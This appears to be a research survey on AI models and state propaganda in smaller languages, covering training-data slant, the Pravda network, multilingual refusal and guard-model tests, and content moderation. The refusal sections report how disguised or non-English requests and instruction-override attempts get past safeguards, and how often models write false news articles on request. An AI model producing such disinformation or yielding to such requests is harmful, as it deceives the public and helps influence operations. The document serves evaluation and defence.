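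The lower a country's press freedom on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more the answers in its national language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models answered about equally favourably in both languages, while the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead of English ones. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so the models do not simply describe all politics more favourably in languages such as Turkmen.

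This study is correlational. Countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways, including wealth and what their citizens dare to post online. The experiments comparing Chinese and English answers show that the language of the question changes the answer. They cannot show that state media are the reason, because Chinese text that officials had not influenced might also be more favorable to China. Only the Llama experiment changed the training data itself. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six.

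They also think the influence has been mostly unintentional so far, since governments wrote this material for their own citizens. They expect it to be strongest in languages that have little training data and one dominant country. The 37-country audit did not test this prediction by comparing languages with more and less text. It also left out languages that the models could not write well enough, including many of the smallest.

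The researchers have since repeated the audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a web page called *Cross-National Audit*. They report the same link between press freedom and favourable answers, but two changes in method make it hard to say whether the slant has grown or shrunk. A panel of six models now judges most of the answers, instead of one model. The researchers also drop any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like other answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent, so their results come from quite different sets of questions. The filter looks for refusals in English or Chinese and may miss some in other languages.

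### The Pravda network

The clearest suspected case of deliberate planting is the Pravda network, which includes the Irish-language news site that fact-checkers found. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The sites only repost Russian media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, often in poor machine translation.

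Counts of the network's size vary because it keeps adding sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) lists 150 sites, in languages that include Czech, Irish and Finnish. Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, reports at least 46 languages, and Källkritikbyrån reports that the network targets more than 83 countries and regions. In one 48-hour period, 97 of the sites published about 20,000 articles. At that rate, they would publish the 10,000 pages in the illustration in about a day. The Finnish site alone had published 14,313 articles by spring 2025.

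Few people visit these sites. The Decoder describes one with fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The low traffic is a main reason some researchers think the operators are publishing for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming. NewsGuard tested the idea by asking ten chatbots, in English, about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33 per cent of their answers and debunked them in 48 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

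The main critics, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site.

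All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in answers to the three questions on well-known false claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected answers on many subjects, so a lack of good sources explains the links better. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, reaches a similar conclusion. In a quick trial, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks.

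The two explanations conflict less than they seem to in the debate. Someone has to publish the pages that fill a data void, and a network that translates everything it can find will fill many voids without targeting them. The critics' evidence does weigh against the stronger claim that the network has changed what models say about well-covered events. But if missing sources are the cause, the problem should be worse in languages with fewer sources. Alyukov and colleagues did not test this, because they asked their questions only in English.

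Two tests from 2026 support the view that results depend mainly on the questions. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots in English. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore, such as the supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of answers, though Claude flagged or contradicted most of those it repeated. The table shows the share of all answers that presented a claim as true, calculated from GDI's results.

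| Test | Subjects | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the network | 10 | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known and obscure claims | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 false stories from three states | 6 | About 25% failed to debunk it fully |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims that mainstream media ignore | 2 | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

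These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because few people ask about Volnoye. GDI also found that Mistral's answers to the same question ranged from denying that Russia had taken the village to stating flatly that it had. A single test may therefore make a chatbot look more or less reliable than it usually is.

### Tests in smaller European languages

In April 2025, Nordic fact-checkers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot questions based on twelve Russian narratives in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The chatbots mostly recognised the propaganda, even when the question assumed it was true. They did worse on recent or little-known stories. Russian sources had claimed that a missile killed a Danish F-16 pilot at an aviation school in Ukraine, which Denmark's defence minister denied. When the fact-checkers asked in Danish whether a Dane had died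 there, Copilot answered yes and gave the Danish Pravda site as its only source. It also answered yes in Swedish, citing a Romanian news report based on unconfirmed claims, so the error did not require a planted page in the user's language.

Källkritikbyrån says its Nordic results contained somewhat less propaganda than NewsGuard's English ones. Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggests this is because English is the most common language across the Pravda network. ISD found little difference between Europe's larger languages, with Russian sources appearing in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in German and French.

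For *Experiment* (2025), the Latvian investigative newsroom Re:Baltica asked five chatbots four loaded questions in Latvian and Russian. All but Gemini cited Kremlin-linked sources. When asked in Latvian how the Baltic states treat local Russians, ChatGPT linked to a fake human rights organisation that the Wagner Group's founder had set up. But most of the Kremlin-linked sources appeared when the question was in Russian. Grok offered 25 such sources across the experiment.

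*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, confirms the difference using 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of Russian answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones. Such sources appeared in 20.9 per cent of Russian answers about Sweden's election that year.

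This finding counts against the simple version of the thin-data argument, because Latvian has far less text than Russian or English. A likely explanation is that most Latvian text is written by people in Latvia, who have a free press, while the Russian state publishes a great deal in Russian. The data-void explanation does not fit well either, since the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and nearly all the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations also did not increase before the vote, which suggests that the assistants' usual choice of sources matters more than any campaign.

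Citations are a limited measure of harm, because the answers were generally factual even when the sources were not neutral. But the assistants rarely identified sources as state-owned, so a voter who followed a link would not have known whose site it was.

### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia makes up much of the usable text in many small languages, so mistakes there affect models more than mistakes in English Wikipedia do. Editors who do not speak a language can quickly fill its Wikipedia. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of Scots Wikipedia. In 2025, Wikipedia's language committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition after its main administrator complained that outsiders had filled it with faulty machine-translated text.

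A model that trains on such pages learns invented words and wrong grammar, and people may then use that model to translate more articles. No published experiment seems to have measured how much this loop damages later models. The damage would mainly be to the models' writing, so some of the language barrier would remain. The Pravda network's poor translations could harm Irish in the same way, regardless of their political content.

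Wikipedia can also pass on planted claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Pravda sites being cited in Wikipedia articles. Källkritikbyrån reports about 1,900 links in 44 language editions. Of these, 1,502 were in Russian or Ukrainian, which leaves an average of about nine for each of the other editions. The links show which editions the network's material has reached, but nine references in an encyclopaedia would hardly affect a model.

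### Filtering the sources

Developers can remove known propaganda sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded blacklisted and EU-sanctioned sites, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian text further by topic. They knew of no earlier model trained this way. The Chinese results suggest that a list of sites would miss a lot, since 88 per cent of the matching documents were on sites that the researchers could not identify as government or news outlets. A list can also miss new addresses. In the Nordic test, ChatGPT refused to link to the Pravda network's older sites but linked to newer ones.

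Filtering search results has a similar limit. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, which cut the number of answers that used them from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites repeated the claim.

Adding reliable text may work better. According to NPR, research by Morgan Wack and others suggests that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. A newsroom, like a propagandist, can influence a model with fewer articles in a small language. In the invented language, 2,000 accurate new articles about NATO would double the reliable text on the subject.

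### Better models, more questions

When a model could barely write Tajik, its answers were of little use, so it exposed few Tajik speakers to propaganda. As the answers improve, more people will ask about politics in Tajik and receive whatever slant the available text contains. Exposure therefore grows as the model's Tajik improves, without any operator having to learn the language or find an audience. Users will also probably read the answers, since they asked about the subject.

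Whether these users end up worse informed depends on what they read before they used chatbots. The 37-country audit compares answers in the national language with answers in English, and an answer in Turkmen can be more favorable to Turkmenistan's government than the English answer but still more critical than a Turkmen newspaper. For people who have only state media, a slanted chatbot may be an improvement. The loss is clearer where independent sources are easy to find and the chatbot doesn't use them. This is true for Russian speakers in Latvia, where an assistant cited hostile-state sources in a third of its Russian answers when it could have translated Latvian reporting.

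## Whether models refuse propaganda requests in every language

A chatbot that writes good Amharic is less useful to an influence operator if it refuses to write propaganda. Models refuse some of these requests, but in recent tests they wrote the requested false stories about half the time or more. The evidence on whether refusals are weaker in low-resource languages is mixed, and almost none of it concerns propaganda.

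### How refusals and guard models work

A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model further to give the kind they prefer. Testers known as red teams look for requests that still produce harmful answers, and developers turn these failures into new training examples.

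This training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of rules to check, so the same model may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and carry it out on the next.

Refusals can transfer between languages for the same reason knowledge can. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses others, and they cite research that traces refusals largely to a single pattern in a model's internal calculations. If a model represents a Swahili request much as it does the English version, the request should set off the same pattern. But a model may understand enough of the Swahili to write an answer and still miss what makes the request harmful, such as a local slur that looks like an ordinary word.

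Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both. Older guard models sort text into fixed categories such as violence or hate speech. Newer ones can apply written rules supplied by the service's operator. Guard models are often much smaller than the chatbots they screen, so a chatbot may write fluent Hausa that its guard model classifies poorly.

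Both safeguards need safety examples, which are much scarcer outside English than ordinary text is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, except for a handful of high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. According to the brief, it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the models, the classifiers around them or both. Developers need to know which, because retraining a chatbot will not fix a classifier that doesn't work in Hausa.

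Safety datasets also contain very little about fake news. In *JailNewsBench*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) used GPT-5 to sort 417,787 items from seven widely used safety datasets. They found that 1,397 items, or 0.33 per cent, concerned fake news, compared with 4.2 per cent for toxic language and 3.9 per cent for social bias.

Requests for propaganda are also harder to refuse than requests for instructions to build a weapon, because much propaganda is legitimate writing put to a deceptive use. A supporter who wants a ten-word comment praising President Marcos may send a chatbot the same request as a marketing firm that plans to post the comment from dozens of fake accounts. Researchers mostly avoid this difficulty by asking models for false stories, so their tests leave out many of the requests that real operators make.

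### Requests for false stories

*A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers gave eight models 324 false narratives, such as the claim that people die after COVID-19 vaccination, and asked for texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. For each narrative, they requested a general version and versions aimed at 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political leaning. The models produced about 1.6 million texts.

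Models often complied with more than 60 per cent of the requests that included a profile, and xAI's Grok complied with over 90 per cent. Adding a profile raised compliance by up to 10 percentage points in every model except Llama, perhaps because adapting a text to an audience resembles ordinary marketing work. Profiles may do more to lower refusals than to persuade readers, since tailoring arguments to the individual added little persuasion in the British trials.

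Every model except Mistral's refused more often when requests were aimed at Russian readers. Models also refused more often when a narrative concerned religion, health or crime, or named someone like Volodymyr Zelensky or Barack Obama. This may be because developers have trained their models hardest on well-known controversies. If so, models would probably refuse to write a rumour about a district governor in Malawi less often than one about Zelensky, whatever the language.

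None of the four languages in this study is low-resource. Hindi comes closest, and the best models now answer exam questions in Hindi almost as well as in English.

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) based their requests on local controversies. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States, in English and Spanish, and from India, in English and Hindi. They grouped the debunked claims into 501 recurring narratives, used GPT-4o to turn these into requests for misleading tweets, and sent the requests to four models from OpenAI and Meta. Several models complied more than 80 per cent of the time in all four combinations of country and language.

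The Indian and American narratives hardly overlapped, even when both were in English, so a developer who translated an American safety test into Hindi would miss most of the falsehoods that circulate in India. The Indian answers were also harder to judge. Human reviewers and the automated judge agreed almost perfectly on the American answers (0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but only moderately on the Indian ones (0.65), mainly because one reviewer was much stricter than the other.

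The Llama models refused Spanish requests more often than English ones, contrary to what one might expect. The smaller Llama seemed less likely to refuse requests in Hindi in some versions of the test, where more than 70 per cent of them succeeded. All four models tested date from 2024.

Kaneko and colleagues tested newer models on far more languages. They took real news articles from 34 countries and territories in 22 languages and asked nine models to rewrite them with invented details that served a political, financial or other motive. The table gives the percentage of requests that five of the models carried out, averaged over the 34 places. The last column covers requests disguised to get past safeguards.

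| Model | Request for a false article | Same request, openly labelled as fake news | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3 | 11.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.9 | 16.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6 | 18.6 | 78.0 |

The leading commercial models refused almost nine in ten requests that said the task was to produce fake news, but only about half of the requests for the same fabrication without that label. Their training seems to have made them better at recognising when a request is described as harmful than at recognising the harmful task itself. This is a weak defence against operators, who have no reason to say that their content is fake.

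Kaneko and colleagues do not settle whether English is better protected. Their results section describes English-speaking countries as the best defended, but their abstract implies the opposite. They also left out countries that have laws against fake news or are politically unstable, because publishing requests for false stories there could do harm. This excluded most places with low-resource languages. South Africa is the only African country included, and its articles are in English. The smallest languages included are Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian, each supported by an EU member state.

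### Weak models can look safe

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested models in languages with less text than these, though not on propaganda alone. They took 300 harmful questions in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud and political lobbying. They reworded each question in six persuasive styles, translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and gave them to five downloadable models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answers were harmful.

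Hindi had the highest average success rate, 72.3 per cent, and Bengali was the most vulnerable language for two of the five models. The researchers suggest that this is because most models were trained on far more Hindi and Bengali than Marathi or Punjabi, so they follow requests in those languages better. They warn against reading the lower rates in Punjabi and Marathi as a sign of safety, since a model with poor Punjabi may write a short or incoherent answer that the judge doesn't count as harmful.

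The pattern is uneven. Qwen3 8B complied most often in Marathi, at 78.9 per cent, which does not fit the explanation. However, when the researchers ranked its answers to identical questions by harmfulness, the Bengali and Hindi answers ranked highest and the Punjabi answers lowest. Hindi's overall lead also comes largely from one model, Nanda, whose developers trained it mainly on Hindi and English. Harmful requests to Nanda succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time in Hindi, 26.2 per cent in Bengali and 23.2 per cent in Punjabi.

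Nanda is the clearest example of weak ability passing for safety, and a rough calculation shows how quickly this protection could vanish. Suppose a model goes along with 80 per cent of harmful requests in Punjabi but manages a usable answer only 30 per cent of the time. A test would record a success rate of

*0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent*

If a new version is just as willing but writes a usable answer 90 per cent of the time, the success rate rises to 72 per cent, even though its safety training has not changed. To keep the rate at 24 per cent, developers would have to cut the model's willingness from 80 to about 27 per cent. The two invented rates are close to Nanda's real ones in Punjabi and Hindi.

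Developers can tell how much of a low success rate comes from refusal by counting refusals and failures to understand separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for Grok, with which requests succeeded less often in low-resource languages than in English, and found that only 2.2 per cent of its answers reflected incomprehension. For a strong commercial model, a low rate in Bengali therefore mostly means refusal. Incomprehension is likely to be mistaken for refusal mainly in small models and in languages with even less text than Bengali.

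### Guard models in African languages

The best evidence on guard models in low-resource languages comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). The paper started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to probe the safety of AI systems. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a set of rules for a chatbot, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers then machine-translated the rules and conversations into African languages, and the final test used ten of these languages.

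The models had to decide whether the chatbot in each conversation had broken the rules. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of violations a model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
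| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), a general model | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

Almost every model scored lower outside English, some much lower. NeMoGuard, an English-only guard model, fell from 36.9 to 1.4. PolyGuard's score held steady but was too low to be of much use in any language. If half of the conversations broke the rules, as the design implies, a program that flagged every conversation would score about 67, so CultureGuard's score in African languages is no better than that program's.

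The middle column is the most relevant to a real service, because a company can keep its rules in English whatever language its customers use. The better guard models lose 12 to 14 points there, a serious but partial decline. The fall in the last column is partly due to the difficulty of reading rules machine-translated into Igbo or Nyanja. The researchers discarded poor translations, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

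Models did better in the African languages that have more text. When everything was in the local language, they misjudged 24 per cent of the conversations in Swahili, 32 per cent in Zulu, 42 per cent in Luganda and 44 per cent in Nyanja. Even in English, errors were most common on politics and government, where judgements often depend on local knowledge. A guard model screening for propaganda would face this difficulty in most of its work.

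Specialised safety training did not always help. When everything was in an African language, the 20-billion-parameter guard model beat its base model (78.3 against 75.4), but the 120-billion-parameter guard model did worse than its base (52.0 against 64.6). The researchers suggest that heavy safety training in English may narrow a large model so much that it loses some ability in other languages. In the middle column, the general Llama model beat all eight guard models. A developer who needs to screen Hausa text might do better with a strong general model, though at a higher cost per message.

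Safety testing depends on how well machines translate. Azime and colleagues rated how ready African languages are for safety benchmarks, based on the amount of text, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. They put 15 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, in the top group, 10 in the next and 33 in a third. The rest of Africa's 2,000 or more languages still lack the basic resources. The ratings reflect whether researchers could build a safety test in a language. They don't measure whether models are safe in it, because their report contains no harmful requests.

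Azime and colleagues point out that developers usually begin by machine-translating English safety data, so failures can go undiscovered where translation is poor. The experience of Abdullahi and colleagues supports this. They had to drop Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, because the machine translations were almost useless. Azime and colleagues nevertheless place Tumbuka in the second-best group.

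### Tests by governments and a pledge by developers

Governments have begun to run their own tests of safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the exercise. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions,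 but not disinformation.

Human reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

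Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these attempts only about half the time.

Some answers were neither harmful nor refusals. One model, asked in Telugu whether a man living in Yokohama was another person's biological parent, produced an incoherent passage about a film star, then switched to English and wrote that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. The participants found more such nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in other languages. They added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, partly because these answers did not fit either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

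The exercise also gives reason for caution about tests that use a language model to judge the answers, as most of the others do. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge rated it acceptable. Such errors make automated tests understate how often safeguards fail. Zhang and colleagues found 93 to 97 per cent agreement between their judge and people, so the problem varies with the judge and the task.

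At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) calls "a set of voluntary agreements". Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists the Indian companies Sarvam and Soket as joining the leading developers. One of the two commitments is to gather evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other is about multilingual evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum describes its aims as stronger multilingual capabilities and better tests for under-represented languages and cultures.

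Those two aims have opposite effects on the risk of influence operations. Stronger capabilities in Marathi make a model more useful to an operator, while better tests might reveal that it doesn't refuse propaganda requests in Marathi. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve capabilities, since a model that writes good Marathi attracts customers. If the tests come later, the pledge could leave Marathi speakers more exposed to influence operations for a while.

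Propaganda does not seem to be a high priority in the industry's multilingual testing. The Forum's brief deals with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, where one successful request could do enormous damage. It suggests full testing in a set of high-priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. That order makes sense for weapons, but it would leave political propaganda in Twi at the bottom because both the subject and the language are low priorities.

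### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which presents one of the first multilingual safety benchmarks, reports that widely used models were significantly less safe in other languages than in English. It also reports that a simple prompting method could cut ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42 per cent. Since this required no retraining, much of the weakness was not due to a lack of knowledge.

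Zhang and colleagues found more mixed results in 2026. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each, to models from five companies, varying the settings that control how random the answers are. The table covers 61 combinations of model and settings. They counted unsafe answers as failures.

| Family | Failure rate | Language with the most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | English in 2 of 5 combinations |
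| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | English in all 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | Often Swahili or Javanese, never English |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | Never English |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | English in all 16 |

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 combinations. A second set of prompts, tested partly on different models, gave a similar count of 22 of 53. The old rule that safety declines as a language's resources shrink still describes many GPT models, but not Grok or DeepSeek. Grok's failure rate was 22.0 per cent in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Its pattern is reversed because it does so badly in English, so the result is not evidence of progress in small languages.

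To separate the possible causes, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing, where statisticians need to tell a weak student from a hard question. They treat each model as a student and each harmful prompt as a question, and estimate

*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty to handle safely in English is β, γ is how much harder the language is overall, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.

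The last difficulty term, τ, shows where low-resource languages still lag. After allowing for everything else, 44 per cent of the prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34 per cent in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 per cent in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of this variation, although a few severe mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" rendered as "warm a car", produced some of the most extreme values. The gaps were largest for physical subjects like theft and weapons, and smaller for abstract ones like discrimination. Propaganda may be more like the abstract subjects, but the study did not test it as a separate category.

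The models' answers also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. Testing each question only once can therefore miss failures that a persistent user would eventually encounter, and the joint government exercise's results came from a single run.

The gap has narrowed in some models, but the evidence does not show that it has closed. None of these studies tested a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, whose exam scores in Yoruba nearly match its scores in English. Better Yoruba should help a model recognise a harmful request, but it also removes any protection that came from the model being unable to answer well. Refusal rates for political requests, published by language with each new model, would show which effect is larger.

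Treating all languages equally would not be enough to stop models from writing propaganda. If GPT-5 treated every language as it treated the average one in Kaneko and colleagues' test, it would still write half of the false articles requested. Most operators also don't need to request anything so plainly false, because they can ask for translations or comments that look like ordinary work.

### Models outside the developers' control

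Refusals only affect people who use a model through its developer or another company that keeps the safeguards in place. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the guard model and train the open model further to change its behaviour. The companies behind Llama, Qwen and Gemma forbid harmful uses in their policies but cannot enforce those policies on a private computer. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead with other tools after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

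Open models also refuse fewer requests to begin with. In Kaneko and colleagues' test, the six downloadable models carried out between 60.6 and 69.2 per cent of the unlabelled requests, while the commercial ones carried out about half.

Commercial models' refusals probably matter most in the languages with the least training text, where small open models are the worst substitutes. An operator working in Portuguese can use a downloadable model instead and lose little quality. Refusals therefore give Yoruba speakers some protection until someone releases an open model that writes Yoruba well.

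## Detection, moderation and fact-checking in smaller languages

A model can refuse to write a false post, but once the post is online, the platform has to catch it. The platform has several chances to do so, and most of them fail more often in languages with little text available. Moderation software is improving quickly in those languages. The shortage of people who can read them is a bigger problem, and TikTok has cut its moderators in the European Union by about two-fifths since 2024.

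Someone might post a false claim, in Tunisian Arabic with a few French words, that polling stations in the Tunisian city of Sfax will close two hours early. Standard Arabic has plenty of text online, but *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) classes the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia as low-resource, although about 100 million people speak them.

### Identifying the language

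A platform first has to identify the language of a post so that it can pick a suitable classifier and, if necessary, a moderator who can read it. Language identification software chooses from a fixed list. If a language is missing from the list, the software discards the text or labels it as a similar language.

Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AFROSCOPE*, trained language-identification software on text in 640 African languages. On a sample of their own test sentences, it had an F1 score of 97.7 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for an earlier tool, GlotLID. General-purpose models did much worse, with 47.4 for Claude Opus 4.7, 45.3 for GPT-5.4-mini and 36.4 for a Gemini Pro model. Newer chatbots may do better, but a small purpose-built program is far cheaper to run on every post.

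The score of 97.7 overstates how well the software would work on social media, because the test sentences came from the same collections as the training text. On text from other collections, the best version scored 77.9 for human-rights documents in 117 languages and 76.0 for stories in 141. More than half of the training text comes from the Bible, even after the researchers reduced its share, and biblical language differs from that of a post about polling stations.

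Many of the errors involve closely related languages. The software mistakes Kinyarwanda for Kirundi, for example, and confuses the Arabic dialects of Tunisia, Morocco and Egypt. Labeling a Kinyarwanda post as Kirundi does little harm if a Kirundi speaker reviews it, since speakers of the two languages understand each other. It matters more if the platform relies on a classifier trained on only one of them. A second check designed for easily confused languages raised the score for Tunisian Arabic from 94.5 to 95.1.

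The software may have more trouble with the French words in the Sfax post than with the dialect, because it assigns each text to a single language. Kwon and colleagues leave code-switching to later work.

### Judging the content

The platform's classifiers then estimate whether the post breaks its rules. To test software for this task, Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026), in *BLUFF*, collected about 200,000 true and false texts in 78 languages, 58 of them low-resource. They trained ten fairly small models, which classify text but do not write it, to tell true from false. After training on English alone, the models averaged an F1 score of 81.9 in high-resource languages and 72.0 in low-resource ones. Training on all the languages raised the averages to 84.7 and 81.0.

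The best model, LaBSE, scored about 97 in both groups, but it had probably learned patterns specific to the sources in this collection. When the researchers tested the trained models on 36,612 texts from 28 other collections, LaBSE's score fell to 47.5, and the best score, from a different model, was 67.3. Models trained on languages in the Latin alphabet averaged 77 on languages written in Cyrillic but only 47 on those written in Arabic script.

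In the Sfax case, better command of Tunisian Arabic would not help a classifier that sees only the wording tell that the post is false, because a true announcement about opening hours could use the same words. A person or a program has to check the claim with the election authority.

Another approach is to look for manipulation instead of falsehood. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, had native speakers mark 25 techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 then sorted the sentences into six broader strategies. On a 100-point scale, the best model averaged 29 in both Bulgarian and Polish, and 23 in Russian.

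The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model for each language to recognise the individual techniques. These models did fairly well on some common techniques, scoring 68 for name-calling in Bulgarian and 59 for loaded language in Polish, but their averages across all 25 techniques were only 24 in Bulgarian, 23 in Polish and 7 in Russian. Russian has far more text online than the other two languages, but the researchers had far fewer labelled Russian sentences to train on, which they think may explain its low average.

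Even a perfect detector of persuasion techniques would be of limited use against propaganda. About half of the sentences in the Bulgarian and Polish debates contained at least one technique, so a detector that flagged them all would flag much ordinary political speech.

### Finding accounts that act together

The platform can also check whether the account that posted the Sfax claim belongs to a coordinated network. Shared devices and posts sent within seconds of each other are suspicious in any language, so a lack of text should affect this step least. Outside investigators have found that comparing wording is less reliable because it misses messages that spread through translation. Coordination is also harder to identify in small communities, where an operator may need only ten accounts to dominate a town's Facebook group, and ten neighbours complaining about the same power cut can look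 like a network.

Erdocia and Walsh describe a Spanish research team's tool that combines patterns in people's language with indirect links between users. It can identify accounts that spread disinformation using comparatively little data, and the team has applied it to Catalan and Basque as well as to larger languages. Spanish and Catalan police and Europol use it. Because the tool identifies people instead of posts, its mistakes could have serious consequences for them.

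### Detecting machine-written text

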